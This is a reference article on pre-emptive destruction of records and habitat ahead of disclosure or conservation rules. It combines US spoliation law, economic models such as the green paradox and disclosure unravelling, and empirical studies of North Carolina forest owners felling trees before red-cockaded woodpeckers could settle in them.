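# Pre-emptive deletion of records and resources before a rule or disclosure duty applies

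## What pre-emptive deletion is and when it happens

Pre-emptive deletion is destroying, degrading or ceasing to create a record or resource because a future rule is expected to cover it. The rule may protect a resource, as when a law forbids logging around the nests of a rare bird, or require disclosure, as when a law gives the public a right to read government files. Some time usually passes between when people hear of the rule and when it applies to them, and during that time they are often free to get rid of whatever it would cover. In *Anticipatory Obstruction of Justice*, Hill (2004) uses the title phrase for a closely related practice, shredding documents before knowing of any specific proceeding that might require them. Pre-emptive deletion is broader because it includes resources such as trees as well as documents, and much of it is legal.

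### The timeline

In an invented case, a county building-inspection office keeps its inspectors' notebooks for ten years. In June the government publishes a bill that would let anyone read the office's files, old and new, from 1 January. The legislature passes the bill in September. In October the director of the office cuts the retention period for notebooks from ten years to two, and in November a contractor shreds eight years of them. A balcony collapses in February. In March a reporter asks for the old inspection notes on the building, and the office truthfully replies that it has none.

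Four dates matter in this case: the first credible sign of the rule (June), its adoption (September), its effective date (1 January) and the first request under it (March). If the rule protected habitat, the last date would be an inspector's first visit. The anticipation period runs from the first credible sign to the effective date, which here is between six and seven months. Both the October order and the November shredding fall within it. Shredding in February would fall outside it, because the access law would already bind the office. Whether the office could then destroy a file that nobody had yet requested would depend on the terms of that law.

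In real cases, the start of the period is harder to date than the end. The effective date is in the statute, but the first sign of the rule might be a leak, a campaign promise or a consultation paper. A researcher who picks too late a start date will count the earliest deletions as normal practice. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Legal Holds, Second Edition* (2019), guidance from an American legal research institute, offers a workable standard from a neighbouring field: when an organisation should anticipate a lawsuit or investigation. A vague rumour is not enough, but a report in a reputable news source can be if it contains sufficient facts and they fit what the organisation already knows.

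The incentive to delete existing records also depends on whether the law has retroactive reach, meaning that it applies to records made before it took effect. The invented law has this reach. If it had covered only files made after 1 January, the director would have gained nothing by shredding old notebooks, though the inspectors would still have had a reason to write less in new ones.

### Habitat and files

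Some rules apply only where a particular resource exists. A landowner may lose the right to fell a forest that shelters a protected species, but the restriction won't apply if the owner has already cleared the habitat. Economists model the owner as weighing the cost of acting now against the expected burden of the rule later.

Disclosure rules depend on a record. By shredding the files, the director changed only what outsiders could find out, and the balcony stayed just as unsafe. The evidence about destroyed records is therefore weaker than the evidence about destroyed resources. Researchers can count stumps, timber sales and bare patches in satellite images across thousands of plots, but shredding leaves very little behind and may also destroy the proof that it happened. Outsiders tend to learn about it when a second copy or a written order survives, or when an employee talks, and those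 cases are unlikely to be typical.

### Four routes

The plainest route is to destroy what exists. It has a date, and often an invoice from the shredding company.

A less noticeable method is to shorten the retention schedule, the organisation's written rule on how long it keeps each kind of record. Once the director has signed the new schedule, the clerks who destroy the records are following policy and may not know why it changed. The dates of the individual deletions will look routine, so anyone reconstructing events later needs to find the date the schedule was amended.

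The office could also keep the notebooks but make them useless or unreachable. It might throw away the index that links each notebook to an address, scan the pages so poorly that nobody can read the handwriting, or send the originals to a private contractor whom the access law does not cover. A landowner can do something similar by thinning a forest until it no longer suits the species.

Finally, people can stop creating the record or resource. Inspectors may report their findings by phone instead of in writing, or a landowner may cut each stand of trees before it is old enough to attract a protected bird. This is the hardest form to detect because nothing is missing, and an observer sees at most a fall in volume. An order to preserve records also doesn't help, since it can't preserve records that were never made.

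### Retention, preservation and spoliation

The legal vocabulary comes mostly from lawsuits, and the account here follows United States law.

The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Defensible Disposition* (2019) states as its first principle that organisations may dispose of information unless a law requires them to retain or preserve it. It recommends disposal as soon as the cost and risk of keeping something outweigh its value. It also quotes the US Supreme Court, which observed in a 2005 case about the accounting firm Arthur Andersen that companies commonly write retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government. A manager who tells staff to follow a valid retention policy does nothing wrong in ordinary circumstances. So a wish to keep records from the authorities does not by itself make deletion unlawful.

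A preservation duty is a legal obligation not to destroy a record, and it may begin well before anyone has to hand the record over. In American civil cases it begins when an organisation reasonably anticipates litigation. Courts ask whether a reasonable party in the same position would have expected the lawsuit, regardless of what the organisation says it expected. The organisation then normally issues a legal hold, an internal order that suspends routine deletion of relevant material, such as the automatic purge of old email or the scheduled disposal of paper files. The hold need not cover every record. One court cited by the Sedona Conference said that a duty to keep every shred of paper "would cripple large corporations". When the matter ends, the hold is lifted and routine deletion resumes.

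Spoliation is the destruction of evidence after a duty to preserve it has begun. One remedy is the adverse inference, where a court permits the assumption that the missing record would have hurt the party that destroyed it. The Sedona Conference traces the doctrine to an English case of 1722, in which a chimney sweep found a jewel and took it for appraisal to a jeweller, who lost it. The court allowed an inference in the sweep's favour that the jewel had been "of the finest water".

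Since 2015, American federal courts have applied a stricter test to electronic records, allowing the inference that lost information was unfavorable only where the party that lost it meant to deprive its opponent of it. Allman (2024) explains in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific “Intent to Deprive” Requirement* that people who destroy evidence on purpose show that they believe it would damage them, which cannot be concluded from a careless loss. The older rules, which vary from court to court, still apply to paper and physical objects.

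None of these terms fits an approaching disclosure law very well, because such a law is not a lawsuit. The director of the inspection office could foresee the law and still have no duty to preserve records, unless a separate statute set a minimum period for keeping notebooks. Such statutes are common in regulated trades, but they vary a great deal by sector and type of record. American health-privacy rules, for instance, impose a six-year retention period on health-care providers.

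### How a lawful act becomes an offence

Suppose instead that the balcony gives way in November, on a Tuesday, halfway through the shredding, and injures two tenants. The shredding on Monday was lawful, but shredding the notes on that building on Wednesday is very probably spoliation, because the office would know that an accident with serious injuries usually ends in court. If the authorities have opened an investigation by Wednesday, the shredding may also be a crime; US federal law provides for up to five years in prison for obstructing certain investigations. Some statutes apply even before an investigation opens, including a 2002 US statute that covers destruction "in relation to or contemplation of" a federal matter.

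Courts decide afterwards when a duty to preserve records began, and they do not always agree on how to do so. In 2009 a federal court in Utah held that a computer manufacturer's duty had begun years before anyone sued it, because it knew of similar claims against others in its industry. In 2018 a Florida court rejected the argument that industry-wide events had put a drug company on notice. An organisation that expects legal claims across its sector may therefore not know whether the duty already applies to it.

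Whether deleting records is a crime can depend on state of mind as well as timing. The Supreme Court overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction for obstruction because the jury instructions were flawed. It said that someone who urges others to shred documents under a retention policy, without a particular official proceeding in mind, is not a "knowingly corrupt persuader" under the statute the prosecutors had used. The Sedona Conference notes that the Court did not decide whether Andersen's staff had such a proceeding in mind.

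### What would show motive

Timing alone does not show motive. To call the director's shredding pre-emptive, an observer would have to show that he knew the law was coming, that he departed from the office's earlier practice, that he shredded selectively, and that no other reason is enough to explain it.

The closest thing in law to this test is the list of signs from which courts infer intent in spoliation cases. Allman names the timing and method of the destruction, the reason some evidence survived and the organisation's existing policies, and adds that the lack of a credible explanation can weigh heavily. Judges rely on such signs because people rarely confess. However, they developed the list for destruction after a preservation duty had begun, so applying it to earlier, mostly lawful acts goes beyond its original purpose.

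**Knowledge.** Hill imagines an employee who has read in the newspapers about an investigation into another division of her company and fears that it will spread to hers. After receiving a reminder about the document retention policy, she shreds documents. She would have been hard to convict under the older federal statutes, which required knowledge of a particular proceeding, because she had only suspicions. For a finding of pre-emptive deletion, her expectation would be enough. In an organisation, the knowledge that matters is that of whoever gave the order, since the clerk who does the shredding may know nothing. Minutes, memos and lobbying letters are the natural evidence of this knowledge. For example, a letter to the legislature opposing a bill makes it hard for an office to claim months later that it had not heard of the bill.

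Identifying a **departure from earlier practice** requires a baseline. If the office had cleared out its old notebooks every November for a decade, another November clear-out would be weak evidence of pre-emptive deletion. *Alyssa Jones v. Riot Hospitality Group LLC* (2024) illustrates how to measure a departure. In that case, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of a waitress's discrimination suit because she had deleted text messages. The defendants noticed that she seemed to have abruptly stopped messaging people she had been writing to almost daily. A forensic specialist then compared the number of messages sent and received between pairs of phones and looked for digital traces of deletion. The gap in messages was clear even though much of the content could not be recovered. She deleted the messages after her duty to preserve them had begun, but the same comparison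 would work just as well on earlier deletions.

The Sedona Conference describes a hypothetical manufacturer whose retention schedule discards test results that show its product is unsafe and keeps those that show it is safe. A court may treat that selectivity as evidence that the company anticipated litigation, even if nobody sued for years. In a 2016 case, the lawnmower maker Deere had a long history of lawsuits over mowers that rolled over, and it had destroyed safety information, but it had done so under its records policy and before the plaintiff's injury. The court found too little evidence of bad faith. Selective deletion is a useful sign that a company anticipated litigation, but its absence is less informative, because someone who fears the whole archive will destroy all of it.

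Deletion is pre-emptive only if the organisation has no other sufficient reason for it, and there are usually several possible reasons. Storage costs money, and staff lose time searching through old material. Privacy law may also require deletion. In the United States, a company that collects children's data online may keep it only as long as is reasonably necessary, and European law generally requires organisations to dispose of personal information once it has served its purpose. Deleting data also prevents it from leaking later, and many organisations are years behind on clearing out old records.

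The last of these is particularly awkward because a new access law is a reasonable reason to clear out old records. From January the office will have to search its archive for every request, and a smaller archive is cheaper to search. The Sedona Conference lists lower "discovery costs and risks" among the ordinary benefits of disposal. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over evidence, and wanting to reduce its "risks" can be an innocent or an evasive motive.

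An observer can ask whether the stated reason fits the particular deletion. Privacy law might explain why an office blacked out tenants' names, but it does not obviously explain why the office destroyed the measurements of their balconies. Where two explanations fit equally well, the observer can't conclude which is right. In a 2023 case that Allman cites, the judge found no intent to deprive because he or she thought it "just as likely" that a company had approved a deletion through inattention.

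If the director of the inspection office had read the bill, he meets the first two parts of the test, because he cut a ten-year schedule to two years within weeks after the bill passed. The case for the third part is weak, because he shredded every notebook over two years old regardless of its contents. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the fourth part, and a letter from August complaining of a flooded storeroom could change it.

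## Economic models of acting before the rule

Economists who study early destruction work out when people benefit from acting before a rule applies, then check whether people act early more often under those conditions. They usually leave aside what a particular owner was thinking. Their models help predict which rules will provoke destruction, and they explain why stronger enforcement sometimes leaves less of the protected resource intact.

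### The landowner's choice

Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, modelled forest owners in North Carolina who risked losing the right to cut timber if the red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird that nests in old pines, moved onto their land. The Endangered Species Act, a US federal law of 1973, makes it illegal to damage the habitat of a listed species, but only where the species is present, so owners may cut down suitable forest that has no woodpeckers. Estimates from the mid-1990s put the timber income lost by housing a single woodpecker colony at $30,000 to $200,000.

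The model has two periods. In period 1 the land has no woodpeckers, and the owner either destroys the habitat or maintains it. Destroying it means developing the land early, here by felling the trees. The owner receives B_D, the value of development, minus C_D, the cost of developing early. For a forest, C_D is mainly the value lost by cutting trees before their best age.

If the owner maintains the habitat, woodpeckers arrive with probability γ. In period 2 the Fish and Wildlife Service, the agency that enforces the Act, detects them with probability δ. Lueck and Michael treat arrival and detection as independent, so the probability of both is γδ. If both happen, the owner may not develop the land and earns only B_A, the value of a permitted use such as quail hunting or raking pine straw to sell as mulch. Otherwise the owner fells the trees at the right age and receives all of B_D.

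The expected payoff from waiting is therefore (1 − γδ)B_D + γδB_A, and early destruction pays when

B_D − C_D > (1 − γδ)B_D + γδB_A

Subtracting B_D from both sides and reversing the signs gives

γδ(B_D − B_A) > C_D

The left side is the loss the owner expects from regulation, and the right side is the cost of escaping it.

Suppose that development is worth 100, the permitted use is worth 20, early felling costs 15 and the woodpeckers have a 50% chance of arriving. If the agency detects them half the time, the expected loss from waiting is 0.5 × 0.5 × 80 = 20, which is more than 15, so the owner cuts. If the agency detects them only 30% of the time, the expected loss is 12 and the owner waits. The owner cuts early when the detection rate is above 37.5%.

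Better detection alone can therefore increase early destruction. The agency has no power over empty habitat, so extra inspectors raise the risk of keeping a forest but not the risk of felling it. Raising detection from 30% to 50% cuts this forest's chance of ending up under protection from 15% to zero, because at 50% the owner fells it early.

An owner whose early felling cost was 25 would wait in both cases, and better detection would raise the forest's chance of protection from 15% to 25%. With these numbers, better detection leaves less protected forest overall if more than two in five owners have the lower cost.

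Lueck and Michael point to other ways of changing the decision. Compensation makes waiting more attractive. If the government paid a restricted owner 40 on top of the permitted use, the expected loss at 50% detection would fall from 20 to 10, and the owner in the example would wait. Requiring development permits could also help by raising the cost of acting early.

The model assumes that the owner is neutral towards risk. A cautious owner would cut sooner, and Lueck and Michael suggest that smaller and less wealthy owners may be more cautious. The model also omits owners who quietly kill the birds, a practice known as "shoot, shovel, and shut up", and those who let the habitat deteriorate slowly. Still, Lueck and Michael found that owners nearer to woodpecker colonies were more likely to cut, as the model predicts for a higher γ.

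The model also omits uncertainty about whether a rule will pass, which matters more for the anticipation period. The government had listed the woodpecker in 1970, so these owners faced an existing rule that did not yet apply to their plots. An owner watching a bill that might fail would multiply the expected loss by the bill's chance of passing. At a 60% chance, the loss of 20 becomes 12, which is less than the 15 it costs to cut early, so the owner waits. Above 75%, the owner cuts. As a bill advances, early destruction should spread to owners for whom it is more expensive.

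### Adapting the model to records

Lueck and Michael wrote about forests. The version for records that follows is this reference's own adaptation, and its numbers are invented. A holder deletes a record early when

r × q × L > V + K + P

Here r is the chance that the new duty covers old records, q is the chance that somebody requests this record, and L is the holder's loss if it is disclosed. The terms that weigh against deletion are V, the record's value to its holder after storage costs; K, the cost of deleting it; and P, the expected penalty for deletion.

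Suppose the director of the county inspection office is deciding whether to shred its notebooks. The director puts the chance that the access law will cover old files at 80% and the chance of a damaging request at 25%. Disclosure would cost the office 200 in lawsuits and lost reputation, so the expected loss from keeping the notebooks is 0.8 × 0.25 × 200 = 40. Shredding them would cost the office 5 plus the 20 they are worth to it, a total of 25, so without a penalty the director shreds them.

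Now suppose that destroying the notebooks carries a penalty of 150, with a one-in-five chance that someone discovers and proves it. The expected penalty is 30, which raises the cost of shredding to 55, so the director keeps the notebooks. If the chance of proof is only one in fifteen, the expected penalty is 10, the total cost is 35, and he shreds them. A heavy penalty may therefore achieve little if shredding leaves few traces.

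The penalty P also depends on the date, and is zero before any preservation duty begins. If the penalty started with the new year, the director would shred his notebooks in November but keep them in January, even if his fears about them had not changed. A penalty that starts only on the law's effective date therefore gives him a reason to shred them before then.

Making requests easier has the same effect as improving woodpecker detection. If the chance of a request were 10%, the expected loss would be 16 and the director would keep the notebooks even without a penalty. An online request form that raised the chance to 25% would lead him to shred them. If the law did not apply retroactively, r would be zero.

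The inequality also helps show whether the proposed access law motivated the shredding. V can be negative because a record costs more to store than it is worth. If V were −10 and shredding cost 5, the office would gain by shredding the notebooks even if nobody had proposed the law. A flooded storeroom lowers V, perhaps by enough to explain the shredding on its own.

### Where records differ from trees

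An owner who fells a forest before a rule applies still sells the timber and gives up only the benefit of waiting, whereas someone who shreds a notebook earns nothing and loses whatever use it had.

This gives some protection to records that people need for their daily work, such as a list of balconies due for inspection. The records most at risk are those that are no longer useful but could still cause trouble, such as notes on an old dispute with a builder. An organisation may also be able to separate the useful parts of a record from the damaging parts, for example by copying the measurements into a new file and shredding the inspectors' comments. That would preserve most of the value and avoid most of the loss.

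Copies also reduce the benefit of deletion. Suppose the office had sent the notes to three people, each with an independent 20% chance of having kept them. The chance that no copy survives is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Shredding the originals now therefore avoids an expected loss of about 20 instead of 40, and the shredding costs 25. A surviving copy might do more damage than the original would have, because people would learn that the office had destroyed its own.

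Some of those copies are held by organisations with their own retention schedules and interests, such as email providers and insurers, and an office can't necessarily make them delete anything. However, a third party can also make evasion easier. If an office hands its only copy to a contractor the law doesn't cover, it lowers q and can still use the record.

### The green paradox

The economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued in *Public Policies against Global Warming* (2008) that if fossil fuel suppliers expect climate policy to lower their future prices, they will extract their stocks faster and so accelerate warming. He named this the green paradox.

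The owner of an oil field can sell a barrel this year or leave it in the ground. With a price of $60 today and an interest rate of 5%, and ignoring extraction costs, waiting a year makes sense only if the owner expects a price of at least $63. If owners come to expect a climate law that will push next year's price down to $55, they sell more now. The extra supply lowers today's price, and people burn more oil before the law begins.

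The effect depends on owners expecting worse conditions later than now. According to *The Green Paradox*, a short account on Sinn's website, owners have no reason to change their plans if policy lowers prices by a similar amount in every period, and they will postpone sales if the larger price cuts come first. For this reason, Sinn (2007), in *Public Policies against Global Warming*, preferred a constant tax on each unit of carbon to a percentage tax that rises over time. A fixed tax of $10 has a lower present value the later the owner pays it, so it gives owners no reason to sell early.

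Economists disagree about how much harm the rush to extract fuel does. In models with a fixed stock of fuel, owners eventually sell all of it, and policy changes only the timing. Lemoine's 2013 draft of *Green Expectations* instead assumes that extraction becomes more expensive as miners exhaust the easy deposits. This fits coal better because the world is not about to run out of it. In that model, an expected carbon price can raise emissions before it takes effect and still reduce total emissions.

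Lemoine tested the idea on a US climate bill that failed. The House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill in 2009, which would have capped carbon emissions from 2013, and the Senate spent the following year on a similar proposal. In April 2010 Senator Lindsey Graham withdrew from the effort the weekend before the proposal's planned unveiling. If the prospect of a carbon cap had been holding down the price of coal, the price should have risen when he withdrew.

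Lemoine (2017), in *Green Expectations*, found that the climate bill's collapse produced unusually high returns on coal futures, which are contracts to buy coal at a later date. The response seemed to come from increased coal storage, as expected if coal had become more valuable to hold. He estimated that the legislative process may have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide by April 2010. That is small compared with annual US emissions of several billion tons, but because the bill never became law, no later cuts made up for it.

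A test based on a single event is fragile. Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, point out that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill unfolded in the same week. They also doubt that anyone can date the news precisely. On a prediction market, the bill's odds of passing fell 5 percentage points on the Saturday and another 5 on the Sunday, then rose almost 5 on the Monday.

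Norman and Schlenker instead compared daily changes in the prediction-market odds of passage with oil futures prices over about a year and a half. Oil prices fell when passage became more likely, and the link was stronger on days of major political news. Much of that news came from committee meetings scheduled well in advance, so it is less likely that oil prices were driving the odds. Norman and Schlenker estimate that passage would have raised current world oil consumption by 2%. Lemoine had avoided prediction markets because few people traded on them and traders might have been watching other prices. The two studies therefore have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement on the direction of the effect more persuasive than either estimate of its size.

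If a law does pass, its later benefits may be much larger than the early damage. In a simulation of a gradually rising carbon price, *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) reports at most a small increase in early extraction, far outweighed by the later decline in fossil fuel use. The early response can also occur without an owner who controls the resource. In *The blue paradox*, McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2019) found it among fishing boats competing in open waters.

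For records, early destruction is more worrying when the bill fails than when it passes. If an office shreds its files because of a proposed access law and the legislature then rejects the bill, the office can't restore them, and the public has no new right to see the records that remain.

### Why silence looks like bad news

A firm with no duty to disclose can still lose by staying silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the argument in 1981. Suppose four firms sell products with expected harms of 10, 20, 30 and 40. Each firm knows its own figure and can prove it, and buyers know that it knows. If all four are silent, buyers assume each product has the average harm of 25, so the firms at 10 and 20 gain by publishing. Buyers then assume an average of 35 for the two silent firms, so the firm at 30 publishes too, and everyone can work out that the last firm is at 40. Economists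 call this process unravelling.

Deleting a bad result is pointless when unravelling works, because buyers assume the worst about a firm that stays silent. Unravelling fails when a firm might truly have nothing to report, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Jung and Kwon developed this idea further in 1988, and *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) uses it in a model of product testing.

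Suppose now that there are many firms, spread evenly over the four levels of harm, and only half of them have tested their products. Buyers can't tell a firm that has no results from one that is hiding them. The tested firms at 10 and 20 publish their results, while those at 30 and 40 stay silent. The untested firms, whose average harm is 25, have nothing to publish, so the average across all the silent firms is about 28. Buyers therefore assume a harm of about 28 for any silent firm, which makes a firm at 40 look less harmful than it is and the untested firms look, on average, more harmful than they are.

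By deleting bad results, a firm can pass for one that never had any results. This works best where many organisations keep poor records for innocent reasons. If buyers knew that 90% of firms had tested, they would rate a silent firm at about 35, and the firm at 30 would rather publish. A law requiring every firm to create and keep a record would have a similar effect, since a missing record would then have fewer innocent explanations. The adverse inference in American courts rests on much the same reasoning.

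### Why mandatory disclosure can discourage testing

Compulsory disclosure could stop firms from protecting themselves by staying silent about bad results, but because firms choose whether to test, it may also lead them to test less. Polinsky and Shavell credit earlier work, including a 1994 article by Shavell, with the observation that firms have more reason to gather information when they don't have to disclose it.

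In an invented example with the same four levels of harm, a firm earns 160, 90, 40 or 10 when buyers believe the harm is 10, 20, 30 or 40. It earns 62.5 if they believe the harm is 25 and about 47 if they believe it is 28. Testing costs half of the firms 25 and the other half 60.

| Disclosure rule | Average profit with a test | Profit without a test | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 86 | 47 | 39 |
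| Mandatory | 75 | 62.5 | 12.5 |

Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that tests can publish a good result and hide a bad one. Testing is therefore worth 39, and the half of firms that can test for 25 do so. Under mandatory disclosure, a bad result reduces the firm's sales. A firm also loses less by not testing, because buyers no longer suspect it of hiding a bad result. Testing is then worth only 12.5, and no firm tests. Mandatory disclosure thus leaves buyers with no information, whereas under voluntary disclosure they would have learned the harm of a quarter of the products, all of them relatively safe.

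The example is deliberately extreme. If tests cost 10, every firm would test under mandatory disclosure and buyers would learn every result. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, depending on how much testing mandatory disclosure discourages. They also find that the choice of rule makes no difference under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, because buyers who know they will receive full compensation have no reason to care about the risk.

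Their model assumes that the state can find out, at least sometimes, whether a firm has information. They defend this by noting that the state can demand documents and compel testimony under oath. Deletion weakens that assumption. If a firm can safely destroy a bad result, it will test, publish good news and delete the rest, as though disclosure were still voluntary. The firm may decide not to test if the state makes deletion too risky.

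The state could respond by ordering firms to test and disclose. Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly control what firms find out, but they think regulators know too little to do so. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how their products withstand a flame for 30 minutes, but don't have to find out whether the smoke is toxic.

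## Forest owners and endangered species: plot data and surveys

The landowner model predicts that people will fell trees earlier where a protected bird is more likely to move in. To test this, researchers need records of the same land at different dates. North Carolina has them because federal surveyors visited its forest plots twice in the 1980s.

### What the Act restricts

The Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to "take" an endangered animal. The Act's definition of "take" includes "harass", "harm", "hunt" and "kill". From 1975 until September 2026, federal regulations also counted some habitat destruction as harm. Under the Fish and Wildlife Service's 1981 wording, an owner harmed wildlife by altering its habitat so badly that animals died or were injured, for example because they could no longer breed or feed. The Supreme Court upheld this regulation in 1995.

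An owner whose land had no woodpeckers could clear-cut old pines solely to keep the birds away, because the cutting would not injure any. Lueck and Michael quote a 1996 guide in which the National Association of Home Builders described a "scorched earth" technique. The association told developers that the surest way to avoid the Endangered Species Act was to keep their land unfit for protected species.

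Felling the same trees can be a crime once endangered birds have settled in them. *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2004) describes a Florida construction company that killed two woodpeckers and cut down 200 woodpecker nesting trees to make room for 4,500 homes. In 1987 the company's penalties, court costs and habitat work came to over $1 million.

Ben Cone, a North Carolina landowner, became famous for felling trees before woodpeckers could settle in them. To protect twelve woodpecker colonies already on his land, the Fish and Wildlife Service stopped him from harvesting 1,500 of his 7,200 acres. A consultant valued the timber on those acres at $2 million. Cone then clear-cut potential habitat on land the agency had not restricted, and shortened his rotation, the time a stand grows before felling, from 80 years to 40. His motive is unusually clear because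 he publicly attacked the Endangered Species Act and sued the agency, but we can't tell from his case how many other owners did the same.

### The North Carolina plots

Lueck and Michael looked for the same behaviour among owners whose cases had not been in the news. They used surveys from 1984–85 and 1989–90, in which US Forest Service crews recorded the trees on the same randomly chosen fifth-acre plots each time. The analysis covers 1,199 privately owned plots of pine or mixed pine and hardwood within the woodpecker's historical range. Owners clear-cut 385 of them, or 32%, during the study period.

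Lueck and Michael measured the risk that woodpeckers would move in by counting the known colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot. A woodpecker may travel up to 15 miles to find a new home or a mate. The average plot had 28 colonies within 15 miles, but the count ranged from none to 526.

They then estimated how the chance of felling changed with the number of colonies, allowing for the age and species of the trees, the productivity of the site and whether a timber company owned it. Some estimates also allowed for the value of the timber or the gain from letting it grow for another year. The table gives the predicted chance that an owner felled a stand during the study period, using the 15-mile count.

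| Age of stand | No colonies | 7 colonies | 171 colonies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 27.8% | 28.0% | 33.8% |
| 50 years | 44.1% | 44.3% | 50.9% |
| 70 years | 61.5% | 61.7% | 67.8% |

Plots in the Sandhills, five counties with one of the largest woodpecker populations in the country, had an average of 171 colonies nearby. For a 50-year-old stand, that many colonies raised the chance of felling by 6.8 percentage points. Seven colonies, the average for the coastal counties with the fewest woodpeckers, made almost no difference.

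Owners near many colonies also felled their trees younger. Moving from 7 to 171 colonies within 15 miles lowered the average age at felling by 3.3 years. Lueck and Michael think it more plausible that a few owners changed their plans drastically, as Cone did, than that every owner cut slightly early. If one owner in ten switched from felling at 70 years to felling at 40, the average would fall by three years.

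They estimated the total loss of habitat by multiplying the extra chance of felling by the area at risk. The Sandhills, for instance, had about 62,900 acres of private pine between 50 and 70 years old, and 6.8% of that is roughly 4,270 acres. Across the southern coastal plain, which includes the Sandhills, the extra felling came to between 5,090 and 15,144 acres, or 0.5% to 1.6% of the 961,000 acres that were old enough for woodpeckers to use. Most of the extra felling was in the Sandhills.

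At 200 acres per colony, the lost forest could have held 25 to 76 colonies. This assumes that the felled stands were large enough and that birds were available to fill them, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. It is still a large number for this species, which had 371 active colonies in the Sandhills in 1990, down from 590 in the early 1980s. Only 84 of the 590 were on private land.

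### How strong the evidence is

The effect is statistically significant at distances of 10 and 15 miles but not at 5. The low figure of 5,090 acres comes from the 5-mile estimate, which is also compatible with no loss at all. Lueck and Michael suggest that some plots very close to colonies already had woodpeckers on them. The owners of those plots could not legally fell the trees, which would hide early felling by their neighbours.

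They also used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and are easier to pass. This is defensible because the model clearly predicts the direction. But in one version of the 15-mile analysis, the estimate is only about 1.7 times its standard error, which would not meet the usual threshold in a two-tailed test.

More fundamentally, woodpeckers do not settle at random. Most of the plots with high counts are in one part of the state, the Sandhills, so anything else that encouraged felling there could look like a response to the Act. Lueck and Michael used the same average timber prices for the whole region because they lacked data on the distance to sawmills. Confidentiality rules also prevented them from learning anything about individual owners, such as whether an owner was in debt or about to retire.

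A difference-in-differences design would deal with part of this problem by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. In 1985, for example, the government tightened its guidelines on how much forest an owner had to leave for each colony. If felling near woodpeckers had then risen while felling elsewhere stayed level, a permanent feature of the Sandhills could not explain the rise. The study has no earlier period to compare, since its first survey took place in 1984–85.

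Public forests offer a partial check, because their managers do not keep the money from timber and so gain little by felling early. Lueck and Michael (2004) studied Oregon and Washington, where the northern spotted owl lives in old forest. Average annual harvests in the national forests fell by 54% between 1978–88 and 1989–96, while those on private industrial land barely changed. This fits the idea that ownership matters, but courts had ordered federal agencies to stop many timber sales, so the managers had little choice. Private harvests had risen between 1982 and 1988. Lueck and Michael suggest that companies may have been anticipating the owl rules, though a recovery in demand for timber could have had the same effect.

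The study also can't show whether the Act helped or hurt woodpeckers overall, because the Act stopped some owners from felling occupied forest and nobody knows how much of that forest they would otherwise have cut.

### Why the effect faded in the 1990s

The 2004 paper, still labelled "draft", repeats the analysis of felling ages for 1993 to 1997, this time with data from a postal survey. North Carolina State University wrote to 2,200 landowners, 200 in each of 11 counties, and 530 replies made up the sample. Lueck and Michael found little sign of early felling. In their preferred type of analysis, the link between nearby colonies and felling age was not significant, and its direction varied between versions. In one version, moving from few to many colonies lowered the felling age by about 0.7 years, compared with 2 years in the matching analysis of the 1980s data.

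By then owners had less to lose from having woodpeckers, because in 1992 the Fish and Wildlife Service had drafted a manual that roughly halved the area of old pine an owner had to keep for each colony. Under the landowner model, fewer owners should therefore find it worthwhile to fell early.

The agency went further in 1995, when it introduced the first Safe Harbor agreements in the Sandhills. States Newsroom's *Conservationists worry Endangered Species Act changes could threaten recovery efforts* (2026) describes how such an agreement works in Louisiana. Officials count the woodpeckers, and the owner agrees to maintain at least that number and look after the habitat. If more birds arrive, the owner may later remove their nesting trees after giving 60 days' notice, so that officials can try to move the birds. The owner no longer loses anything by attracting more woodpeckers and so has no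 reason to fell early. By 2003, according to Lueck and Michael, Safe Harbor and similar agreements covered nearly half of the known woodpeckers on private land.

These changes could plausibly explain the weaker result, but the survey can't confirm that they do. Safe Harbor began midway through the period, so it can't account for owners' decisions in 1993 or 1994. The survey also had less information about the trees and their value, as Lueck and Michael acknowledge. It left out timber companies, and it sampled owners instead of points in the forest, which gave small properties more weight.

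The sample was also too small to show that the effect had disappeared. The standard error on the 15-mile estimate for the 1990s is about as large as the effect found in the 1980s.

One survey finding seems to support the model. Owners who sold pine straw, which they can do while woodpeckers live in the trees, tended to let their trees grow older where there were more colonies. However, the estimated effect is implausibly large. It implies that a straw seller would wait about 170 years longer to fell if the number of colonies within 10 miles rose from 3 to 66. The direction of the effect makes sense, but its size probably reflects the behaviour of a few owners, since only 6% of those surveyed sold any straw.

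### What owners had heard

Lueck and Michael's plot data showed where the woodpeckers were but not whether the owners knew about them. An owner who didn't know about a nearby colony can't have felled trees because of it. Zhang (2004), in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, addressed this more directly, finding that owners were 25% more likely to fell trees when they knew or thought that woodpeckers lived within a mile.

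This is better evidence of motive than distance alone, but an owner who is already planning to sell timber may hire a forester, who then points out the woodpeckers. The owner would then have planned to fell before knowing about the birds. Owners who are asked after the event may also misremember what they knew and when.

Some studies use the dates of public announcements rather than relying on memory. List, Margolis and Osgood (2006), in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, studied land near Tucson, Arizona, within the habitat of the cactus ferruginous pygmy-owl. The government proposed protecting the owl in 1994, listed it as endangered in 1997 and designated critical habitat for it in 1999. Basilevac, in *Understanding the Endangered Species Act*, describes a lawsuit over whether building a high school would unlawfully harm an owl, which would have made the risk clear to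 anyone planning to build.

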